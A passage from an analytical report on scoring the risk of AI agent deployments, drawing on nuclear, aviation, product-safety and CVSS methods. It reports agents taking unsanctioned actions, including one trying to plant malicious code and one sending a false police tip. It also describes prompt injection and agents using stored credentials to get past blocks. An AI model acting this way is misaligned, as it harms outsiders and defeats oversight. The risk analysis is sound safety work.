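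The INES rating came sooner. The NRC's *Summary of Meeting with the NEI on the International Nuclear Event Scale* (2002) shows that the agency had reported the damage to the IAEA as Level 3 by the end of July 2002. The chart then in use described that level as a near accident with no safety layers remaining. At the same meeting the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, complained that some of the scale's other criteria were too conservative and worried that a high rating for a minor event would reduce public confidence.

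The IAEA's later manual has a rule for structural defects that shows how a lid that never broke can rate so highly. The rater first rates the event as if the part had broken, then lowers the rating to allow for how unlikely the break was. A burst lid could have caused a large loss of coolant. That is an unlikely initiator, which gets a 2 if it occurs, even when the emergency cooling is in perfect order. The rater might then keep the 2 or reduce it to 1, depending on how close to bursting the lid seemed, which the manual leaves to the rater's judgement. Years of neglected corrosion would justify adding another level for safety culture, making the final rating a 3 or a 2.

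Both of these ratings concerned the lid. Later in 2002 FirstEnergy found that loose paint and other debris could clog the emergency sump, from which pumps recirculate water to the core after a loss of coolant. It also found that debris could wreck the high-pressure pumps. The NRC rated the sump problem Yellow and the pump problem White. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a Yellow Finding* (2003) explains that failures with separate causes get separate colours, and that staff rate each one as if the others did not exist. Separate ratings are meant to direct inspectors to what the company did badly, and the agency concedes that the process is "not intended to be a process which determines integrated plant risk".

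Other NRC staff did calculate the combined risk. In the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), the three conditions together added 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over one year, which is 60 times the threshold for Red. Most of that came from a single path:

- a 3 per cent chance that the lid would cause a large loss of coolant during the year;
- a 20 per cent chance that debris would then clog the sump (the middle of a range from 10 to 40 per cent);
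- an 80 per cent chance that cooling through the sump would not recover.

Multiplying these gives 4.8 in 1,000. In the model, a large loss of coolant has a frequency of 5 in a million a year when the lid is sound, so a clogged sump would hardly ever matter. The corroded lid made that accident 6,000 times as likely, which made the sump far more important. A rater who assumes every other safeguard is sound will miss this effect.

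The NRC relied on expert judgement for the state of the lid and could not put a proper uncertainty distribution on its estimate, so its staff varied the assumptions instead. Changing only the assumption about how the sump behaved moved the estimate from a few in 1,000 to several in 100, but the whole range is far above the threshold for a Red rating.

### Aviation: the most credible accident and the remaining barriers

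An airline's safety office has to rate many reports from crews and engineers. Nearly all describe events in which nobody was hurt, and the office has no accident model for most of them. In 2010 ARMS, a working group of aviation safety specialists, published a method for rating these events called the Event Risk Classification. Airlines apply this industry method to themselves, and it consists of only two questions.

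The rater first decides what the most credible accident would have been if the event had escalated. The rater then judges how effective the remaining barriers were between the event and that accident, ignoring any that had already failed. A rating of "not effective" means that only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident.

| Most credible accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
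|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (aircraft lost, or three or more deaths) | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major (one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage) | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a controller clears an airliner to land on a runway where a maintenance truck is parked. The airport's ground radar should raise an alarm but is out of service. At a height of 60 metres, the pilots see the truck and climb away. The most credible accident is a collision at landing speed, which would be catastrophic. The controller's check and the radar have both failed, so the only remaining barrier is the crew seeing the truck. The day is clear and crews train for this manoeuvre, but the pilots have only seconds to act. A rater might judge this barrier's effectiveness to be minimal and score the event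 500, which calls for immediate investigation. If there had been fog and the truck had happened to drive off before anyone noticed it, only luck would have prevented the collision, and the score would be 2,500.

None of this requires an estimate of how often trucks park on runways, because the event has already happened. The safety office later learns how often such events recur by adding up the scores of similar reports.

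In the agent case, the near miss in which the database survived only because a password had expired would score 50 times as high as the same command blocked by a well-built sandbox. The most credible outcome is the same for both, but the expired password would be rated "not effective" as a barrier and the sandbox "effective".

The missing sandbox is a standing problem, not an event, and ARMS has a separate method for rating such problems. Unlike the method for events, this one requires the rater to estimate frequencies: how often a triggering event occurs, how often the barriers fail to keep it from becoming dangerous, and how often the attempt to recover fails. The rater also estimates how severe the accident would be.

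### Consumer products: an injury as a chain of steps

European authorities use Safety Gate to alert each other to dangerous consumer products. They may have to judge a product before it has injured any customer. Under the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, the assessor describes, step by step, how the product could injure someone, then estimates the probability of each step. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that one unit of the product will cause that injury during its foreseeable lifetime.

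The assessor then grades the injury from 1 to 4. Level 1 needs no more than first aid. Level 2 may require a visit to an emergency department but heals more or less completely within about six months. Level 3 normally means a hospital stay and lasting effects, and level 4 covers death and severe disability. The two results meet in this table:

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
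|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
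| Under 1 in a million | Low | Low | Low | Low |

In an invented example, a phone charger has poor insulation, with a 1 in 50 chance of failing during the charger's life. If it fails, there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone is touching a metal part of the phone, a 1 in 10 chance that this person is also touching something earthed, such as a tap, and a 1 in 4 chance that the shock is fatal. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 20,000, which, with a severity of 4, makes the risk High.

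The same charger could also burn someone's hand. With a severity of 2 and a probability of 1 in 2,000, that scenario would be rated Medium, but the charger stays High because it takes the rating of its worst scenario. The guidelines also tell the assessor to repeat the calculation with other plausible values. If the insulation fails in 1 charger out of 20, the probability of the fatal scenario rises to 1 in 8,000 and the rating to Serious, so the assessor should test the insulation before debating the assumption about taps.

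The multiplication is correct only if each step's probability is conditional on the previous steps having happened. People who charge their phones beside the bath are more likely than others to be touching both the phone and a tap. An assessor who separately estimates how common each behaviour is in the whole population will underestimate the combined probability.

The table's rating also doesn't depend on how many chargers are on sale. If each charger has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing someone over its lifetime, a million chargers would cause about 50 deaths and a hundred would probably cause none, yet both get the same rating. That is tolerable for a regulator deciding whether a product is fit to sell, but a company with a single deployment that reaches 200,000 customers has to record exposure separately.

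### Which parts carry over to AI

The NRC could calculate a figure for Davis-Besse because it already had a model of that plant. The model contains event trees, which are diagrams that start from an initiating event and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works. It also has a normal frequency for each initiating event and a failure probability for each component. The plant's design had changed little enough that these numbers still applied, and the deficiency in the high-pressure pumps dated from the original design.

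AI developers mostly have none of this. Nobody has a tested failure rate for the safeguard "the model ignores hidden instructions" that holds after the next update or across every company's tools and permissions. A rating process with a 255-day goal would often finish after the coding agent had changed. The NRC's colours also measure an increase in risk over a known baseline. For an agent, that baseline would be the risk of the same deployment with its sandbox in place, which is just as hard to estimate.

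The rule that only poor performance gets a colour is a further obstacle. It works in an industry with detailed requirements. But if no law, contract or company policy requires a sandbox, an AI auditor who copied the rule might have nothing to rate, even though an agent without a sandbox is equally dangerous whether or not one is required. AI auditors would do better to rate the condition first and decide separately who, if anyone, was at fault.

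The NRC's method for handling the corrosion rate does transfer to AI. Its staff checked how the highest and lowest defensible values affected the result. If both values lead to the same band, the disagreement between experts doesn't affect the rating. Otherwise, the honest result is the range, reported with the measurement that would narrow it.

Rating by remaining barriers transfers to AI even better. Over thousands of sessions, the company in the agent case should expect the agent to read a malicious web page or issue a destructive command at some point. No sandbox or approval step separates such an event from the live database, and the agent can read the key. The only remaining protection is the model's own good behaviour, which is hard to count as a barrier when it is also the thing in doubt. By the logic of the INES table, this is an expected initiator with inadequate protection, which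 is the worst cell. An auditor can reach that conclusion from the configuration and the access rights, without estimating the probability of a data loss.

The cluster case is harder to rate. Accounts still limit who can start a job, and the missing log would mainly have detected misuse, not blocked it. The likely initiator is also a person who decides to misuse the models, and the IAEA excludes security events and malicious acts from INES. Broken diesels don't make grid failures more frequent, but an employee who knows that nobody keeps records may be more tempted to start a job. The same applies to the hidden instructions in the agent case, because attackers look for deployments without protection. The frequency band for a deliberate act therefore depends partly on the missing barrier, and a rater should not treat the two as separate facts.

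A count of barriers means little unless the barriers fail independently. Suppose a company gives its agent three barriers, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if whatever defeats one barrier has an even chance of defeating the next, all three fail together once in 400 attempts, 2,500 times as often. Testing each barrier separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still fail once in 100 attempts.

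Nuclear engineers call this problem common cause failure, and the IAEA accounts for it by raising the rating one level. Since a level on INES stands for roughly a factor of ten, that would cover only a small part of the difference in this example. Machines also fail together for reasons that engineers can list, such as a flood or a bad batch of parts. Unlike a pump behind a shut valve, a coding agent may try another route when it is blocked, because developers want it to find ways to finish its task. For example, it may use a stored credential to change the setting that blocked its command. If a second model reviews the agent's commands, the same hidden text may mislead both, especially if they come from the same developer.

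A rater can reduce this error by grouping barriers by what would defeat them. Two safeguards that depend on the same password, machine or model count as one layer until someone has attacked them together and found that they hold. In the agent case, suppose the company responds to the finding by adding a sandbox and an approval prompt. If both run on the developer's machine and the agent can edit their settings through its shell, the company has added at most one barrier.

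## What does observed exposure tell a rater, and what does a clean record prove?

Suppose an auditor has counted the barriers in the agent case and given the missing sandbox a high rating. The company may reply that its developers have used the agent 3,000 times and nothing has gone wrong. To judge that reply, the auditor has to separate three kinds of evidence. Reach is how many people and systems have been exposed, and for how many hours. Exploitation is whether an attacker, an employee or the agent itself has used the weakness. Outcome is whether anyone has recorded harm.

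METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes two attacks on its own systems, only one of which caused a loss. In May 2026 attackers probed its public systems and tried to get internal data through a connection point that METR had exposed by accident. The attempt failed, although anyone on the internet could reach the connection point. Two months earlier, attackers had stolen a key for paid access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. METR calls both events near misses, but the theft was a small incident if financial loss counts as harm.

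| Evidence | Agent case | Cluster case |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 60 developers, 3,000 sessions in six months, records of 200,000 customers | About 150 accounts over eight months, number of jobs unknown |
| Exploitation | None known, but nobody has checked whether the agent ever followed hidden instructions | No known misuse, and no job records to search |
| Outcome | No known harm | No known harm |

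The company's reply gives a figure for reach and a statement about outcome but leaves out exploitation. The agent may have followed hidden instructions several times without breaking anything a developer would notice. Internet scans that count reachable AI servers also leave out exploitation, because they measure only reach.

### Exposure in car safety and software security

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, exposure directly affects a hazard's rating. The rater scores how severe the injuries could be, how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid them, and how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. The three scores together give a level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous engineering.

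A fault that could easily kill someone and that few drivers could control gets a D if it is dangerous in situations that come up on almost every drive. The same fault, though just as deadly, gets a C if those situations come up about once a month, a B if they come up a few times a year, and an A if most drivers meet them less than once a year.

Two rules in the standard limit how far a manufacturer can lower its exposure rating. The rater may not count how many cars contain the part, so a rare model doesn't get a lower rating for being rare. The rater also may not divide driving situations so finely that the exposure level drops without good reason. Otherwise a manufacturer could split driving into narrow situations, such as wet motorways at night, until each one looked rare. The company in the agent case could do the same by rating each type of coding task separately.

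FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of security flaws in software from 0 to 10 and can adjust the score for evidence of exploitation. In version 4.0, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a server scores 9.3 if attackers are already using it. The score falls to 8.1 only if the rater has reliable information about threats and it contains no sign of an exploit. A rater without such information leaves the field blank, and the calculation then assumes the worst, so the score stays at 9.3.

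FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that somebody will observe attempts to exploit a particular flaw in the next 30 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws for which it has reliable evidence of exploitation, including failed attempts. CISA adds a flaw only after it has that evidence, so a flaw can have a high EPSS score weeks before it enters the catalogue, or without ever entering it.

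CISA's catalogue and EPSS scores don't help much with the two invented cases, because both cover published flaws that have a standard identification number, and a company's decision to run an agent without a sandbox doesn't have one. Its absence from the catalogue is therefore no evidence that attackers ignore such agents. An EPSS score also describes activity anywhere on the internet, so a rater can't use it to tell how likely an attack on one particular company is.

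### Should low exposure lower the rating?

ISO/IEC put exposure under probability and OPSS put it alongside severity, and each is right about a different part of reach.

The amount of use belongs in likelihood. If the agent does something destructive in one session out of 10,000, cutting its use from 6,000 sessions a year to 60 lowers the yearly chance of a destructive session from about 45 per cent to 0.6 per cent, but it doesn't make a leak of the customer database any less severe. The number of people who can set off the hazard, in this case the 60 developers, belongs in likelihood for the same reason.

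The number of people the hazard can hurt belongs in severity, but a low number should count only if something enforces it. If the agent's key opens all 200,000 records, the worst leak is still 200,000 records, even if the developers say they normally work with test data. Limiting the key to a copy of the database with 200 customers in it would make the worst leak a thousandth of the size.

Exposure time is a weaker guide to likelihood when an act is deliberate. The ISO 26262 approach works because the timing of a part's failure doesn't depend on how dangerous the road is. In the cluster case, an employee who wants to copy the weights needs only one unlogged job and can choose when to run it. Logging jobs for 23 hours a day would cut the unlogged time by 96 per cent but barely hinder that employee. A rater should therefore estimate accidents and deliberate acts separately, and give a short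 window of exposure much less weight when rating deliberate acts.

It seems better for a rater to use the observed exposure, even when it is low, than to ignore it. A rater who ignored exposure would give the same priority to an agent that runs once a month and one that runs 10,000 times a day, which would waste engineers' time. The argument for ignoring low exposure is that it can change overnight, for example if a developer writes a script that starts a hundred sessions. The rater can allow for this by writing the observed figure into the finding as an assumption and letting the rating lapse when use goes above it. Where nobody has measured exposure, the rater should use whatever the access rights permit, which in the cluster case is 150 people at any hour.

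### What a thousand clean runs rule out

Suppose every run of a system has the same chance p of causing harm, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 0.3 per cent a run. At 10,000 runs a day, that rate would mean about 30 harmful events a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the record doesn't rule out any rate below the bound.

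This assumes somebody would notice every harmful event. If people notice only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). When they notice one event in five, 1,000 runs with no known harm give a bound of about 1.5 per cent, or 150 events a day. As d gets closer to zero, the bound passes 100 per cent and the record cannot rule out any rate of harm.

Without a job log, the cluster case is close to that extreme. The owner would have seen the same quiet eight months whether somebody misused the models every week or nobody ever did.

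The agent's record is better. With 3,000 sessions and perfect detection, the upper bound is 0.1 per cent a session, or about six harmful events a year. If the company notices only one in five harmful events, the bound rises to 30 a year. A rate of one destructive session in 10,000 would have produced a clean record 74 per cent of the time, so the record is only weak evidence against that rate. Bringing the bound down to it would take 30,000 clean sessions, or five years at the present pace. For the leak of customer records, which the staff put at 1 in 200 a year, the same approach would take about 600 years without a leak, so a company can't rely on a clean record to estimate the probability of such a rare event.

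The formula also makes the bound too low because it assumes that sessions are independent, and sessions by the same developer on the same code are not really independent. If each of the 60 developers had in effect repeated a single session 50 times, the company would have only 60 separate trials and a bound of about 5 per cent. If the supplier updated the model a month ago, only the last 500 sessions involve the present version, and the bound for those is 0.6 per cent. If no attacker has yet targeted the company, the record contains no evidence about how the agent would respond to one.

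The fraction of events people notice is often the least certain number in the calculation, but a company can estimate it by having staff stage harmless test events and counting how many their colleagues report. If colleagues report 4 out of 20, the estimate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 8 to 42 per cent. If people notice only 8 per cent of events, 1,000 runs with no reported events put an upper bound of about 3.7 per cent on the event rate.

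A published clean record is hard to interpret without knowing how much was checked and how reliably. In August 2026, METR said that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. To put an upper bound on the rate of such hacks, a reader would need to know how many runs the scan covered and how likely it was to catch a hack.

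### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

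Ten out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. This is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the intended limits. AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

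The interval is too narrow even for the rate in that one test, because it treats the runs as independent when they weren't. One agent left messages and other material in public, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

Pooling the models hides a large difference between them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent) contained an unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs, but the upper bound on their pooled rate is still about 7 per cent.

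A rater who looked only at outcomes would see no harm in 122 runs and calculate an upper bound of 2.4 per cent on the probability of harm per run. The 10 runs in which an agent went beyond its task are more worrying. None of them caused harm, but with so few runs the upper bound on the probability of harm in such cases is 26 per cent. AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. An auditor of the agent case, where the agent also has open internet access, can use the test as evidence that the path to harm is credible, but needs other evidence to estimate how often harm would occur.

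During the test, general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the institute's systems, but nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked. The institute is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed, so a rater should not treat those evaluations as clean yet.

### Six runs out of 141,006

The largest published search of this kind began after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents in which Claude, while attempting a hacking exercise, gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, four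 of which affected the same organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, or one incident per 47,000 runs.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything, so if the company had waited for complaints, its record might still be clean. Claude was also told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew. A rater who relied on the documentation would have put the agents' reach outside the test at zero.

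Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, but the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while preparing material for outside investigators. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs.

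Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the share it misses is 53 per cent. The known incidents may also be easier to find than others. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the monitor would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The company reports that its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably.

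A search for severe cases also doesn't establish whether milder ones occurred. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further categories, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company considers these much less severe and says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

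A record can look clean for weeks after an incident. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, said Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. If the company in the agent case took as long to notice harm, about 1,200 of its 3,000 sessions would be too recent to count as clean, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1 to about 0.17 per cent.

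The rate in the UK test was almost 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first review, but the agents in the UK test weren't necessarily 2,000 times as dangerous. The UK test counted any unsanctioned action against outsiders, while Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems. The UK runs also all came from one difficult exercise with the internet open by design, while Anthropic's came from many exercises, in most of which Claude may have had no reason to look beyond the task.

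Anthropic's later experiments support that last explanation. Anthropic reports that in a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Yet Mythos 5 accounted for only one of the six runs in the original review. The company is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, but the low rate in the review may largely reflect how rarely a model met that situation. How often a model meets it is exposure in the ISO 26262 sense. Exposure can rise quickly, so the old rate may not hold if a company starts giving its agent harder or badly specified tasks.

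### What the published records leave out

To apply a rate from one setting to another, a rater needs to know what went into it. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations dated between January 2025 and September 2026 to check whether published records contain enough information for this.

His model treats an agent's work as a series of attempts. Each attempt can finish the task, end in a safe stop, or have an effect outside the agent's permitted scope, which he calls an escape. Otherwise the agent carries on, up to a limit of K attempts. The chance e of an escape on any one attempt is the product of two others:

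e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, and b is the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. If these chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

F = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

where h is the chance that an attempt ends the work in any of the three ways.

Suppose that on each attempt the agent has a 5 per cent chance of finishing, a 1 per cent chance of stopping safely and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape. With a limit of 50 attempts, the chance of an escape is about 0.16 per cent per session. If the task is impossible, that rises to 0.39 per cent. If the developer also raises the limit to 500 attempts, it reaches about 1 per cent. The rate per session is then about six times as high, although the chance of an escape on each attempt hasn't changed.

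Impossible tasks seem to matter in practice. Using OpenAI's published figures on the Hugging Face breach, Bouke calculates that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task on an unsanctioned message board if no model had ever solved it. The ratio compares tasks, not attempts, and assumes that OpenAI's percentages all refer to the same set of tasks.

A rater also needs to separate how often an agent attempts a prohibited action from how often its attempts succeed. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. A record of outcomes alone would show a rate of 12 per cent. Anyone who removed the barriers because of that figure could face a rate of up to 92 per cent.

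None of the 102 evaluations recorded everything the model needs. Only 26 released even part of their step-by-step records, and only 23 distinguished, at least partly, between blocked attempts and successful ones. 79 did not separate running out of attempts from failing the task. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time, so a reader cannot compare their rates directly.

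A more basic gap is that the incident reports describe the attempt that succeeded but omit how many came before it and how many the barriers stopped. In 20 of the 22 cases the agent had an effect outside its permitted scope, but this is weak evidence of how often barriers fail, because stopped attempts are rarely reported. Bouke adds that if agents conceal what they do, records will miss some attempts and escapes, and estimates of both will be too low.

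His counts also have weaknesses. One auditor did the first extraction, although all the incidents and a sample of the evaluations were rechecked without reference to the first answers. He read only 67 of the evaluations in full. On some questions he also recorded "no" when a source didn't mention the point, so a few evaluations may have better data than the audit suggests.

Only one of the 22 incidents came from deployment. Agents in ordinary use may be safer, since their filters are on and most of their tasks are not hacking exercises, or fewer people may be watching them. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use are still at an early stage. The problems they list include keeping logs across distributed infrastructure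 and a lack of shared information about incidents. They also warn that tests before release cannot account for real-world conditions, so the many evaluations do not make up for the missing deployment records.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece from October 2026, proposes a standard record for near misses that covers the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, how people detected and contained the event, and any effects on others. These details would help other organisations find the same weakness. Even many such records would not give an incident rate, because they don't include the number of runs in which nothing happened.

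The company in the agent case could start collecting the missing numbers with the next session. It would need to record every command the agent attempts, whether each one was blocked, whether the agent stopped on its own, and how many attempts it was allowed. It should keep these records where the agent cannot edit them. The cluster owner would first have to count the cluster's jobs.

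## How are the hazards of AI agent deployments scored?

In the agent case, an auditor can find out within a day or two what the agent can do, who can influence it and what would stop it, even without a record of past harm. Several recent scoring schemes turn those facts into a number.

### What makes an agent's setup hazardous

An agent acts through its tools, the functions it can call to read or change something outside itself. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, sorts tools into three types: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something, for example by editing a file or moving money. An agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot delete anything. Agents in real use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and Stein attributes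 these accidents to tools that allowed irreversible actions.

A narrow tool does one job, such as transferring a single cryptocurrency, while a general-purpose tool, such as a shell or a web browser, lets the agent do almost anything a person could do with it. This makes it hard to tell from a list of tools what the agent might do.

Credentials determine what the tools can reach. The shell in the agent case would be much less dangerous if the developers' machines held no database key. Open internet access lets strangers put instructions in front of the agent and lets the agent send data out. Long-term memory can keep a hostile instruction active after the session in which the agent read it.

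Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how a company configures it, not on which tools it has. The same coding agent may ask for approval before every command, or never ask if a developer turns the prompts off. A missing approval step, sandbox or log makes the agent more dangerous.

These features are more hazardous in combination, because a hidden instruction can cause harm only if it reaches the agent and the agent has the access to carry it out. An agent is fairly safe from such an attack if it reads the open web but holds no keys, or if it holds keys but reads only trusted text. In the agent case, the agent both reads the web and holds keys.

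### How common powerful tools are

Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting agents to tools. Download counts gave an estimate of use for about a quarter of them. Action tools' share of use rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026, mainly because of growth in general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite the same study for the claim that half of tool downloads are for unconstrained environments, and that most of those downloads are of tools that can act as well as read.

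Software development accounts for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of the downloads, so the agent case is ordinary. Most action tools support work that Stein classes as medium-stakes, although tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Stein bases these classes on an American database of occupations, which rates how much the decisions in each job matter. A tool that edits files therefore counts as medium-stakes even if one of those files controls a live payment system.

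Stein could not observe whether anyone ran the downloaded tools, or with whose credentials, and the study excludes tools that companies build privately. The trend is still large enough to matter for scoring. If most agents can act in unconstrained environments, a scheme based mainly on whether an agent has powerful tools will rate most agents high and give little help in deciding which to fix first.

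Tool lists also change quickly, so a score that depends on the tool list can be out of date within weeks. AI coding agents helped write 6 per cent of new tool servers (programs that offer tools to agents) in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026.

### A software score with an uplift for agency

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The rater starts with a CVSS score for the technical weakness, B, and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

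uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × E

score = (B + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. E is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if nobody has. M is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. The result runs from 0 to 10, with High starting at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

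A rater without better information uses 0.97 for E and 1 for M. OWASP justifies the high value of E by noting that attacks on agents often consist of plain language, so turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work.

The table gives scores for the agent case as it stands and after two repairs. In the repaired version, each session runs in a sandbox that contains a copy of the code and a test database of invented customers. The agent keeps its internet access but can no longer reach the rest of the company's systems. It receives a key that expires after an hour and opens only the branch of code it is working on, instead of reading stored keys.

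| Factor | What earns a full point | Now | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without a person's approval | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad tools with high authority | 1 | 0.5 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive what it does | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 | 1 |
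| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles while running | 1 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with many other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools, or write and run code | 1 | 1 |
| Sum (F) | | 8.5 | 6.5 |

Some of these values are debatable. Persistence gets a full point because stored keys survive from one session to the next, and OWASP gives retained administrator credentials the same score in one of its worked examples.

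The OWASP example closest to B is an agent that accepts hostile instructions from outside and can infect the systems behind it. This example has a CVSS score of 9.4. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.97, or about 0.5, so the agent case scores 9.9, which is Critical.

If the sandbox confines the damage to one system, B falls to roughly 8.7, OWASP's figure for a comparable weakness with contained effects. Together with the lower factor sum, this gives a score of 9.5, which is still Critical. Only a lower M moves the score out of that band. A sandbox that nobody has attacked counts as partial mitigation, which brings the score to 7.9 (High). If testers attack the sandbox and it holds reliably, M falls to 0.67 and the score to 6.4 (Medium).

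The factors meant to capture agency therefore have almost no effect here. All ten together can add less than 0.6 points when B is 9.4, but more than 7 when B is 2.1. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers. The weakness's score rises from 2.1 (Low) to 7.1 (High). If nobody had yet demonstrated the attack, E would be 0.5 and the score only 4.7. OWASP recommends constraining the agent in such cases, because patching the technical flaw would barely help.

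All ten worked examples are rated High or Critical, although four start from a CVSS score of Medium or Low. This is partly because every example assumes that no safeguard works. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which limits it to 6.7 out of 10, so no agent with strong safeguards can be rated High, whatever it controls. OWASP says the designers chose 0.67 by consensus and that the value is provisional until organisations report data.

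The sum also doesn't capture how features combine. At a given B, blocking web access and removing the keys would each lower F by a fixed amount, whether or not the company had already done the other.

OWASP tells raters not to average AIVSS scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. This is sensible, since the formula adds and multiplies ordinal judgements, whose levels are ranked but not necessarily evenly spaced. The decimal place therefore carries little information.

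### Impact multiplied by autonomy

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, designed a score for banks and other financial institutions, which already have to keep an inventory of their models and sort them into tiers. The formula is:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the worst financial or operational harm the agent could cause, scored from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information gets a 1, one whose recommendations inform an important human decision gets a 5, and one that can make trades or credit decisions without confirmation gets a 10.

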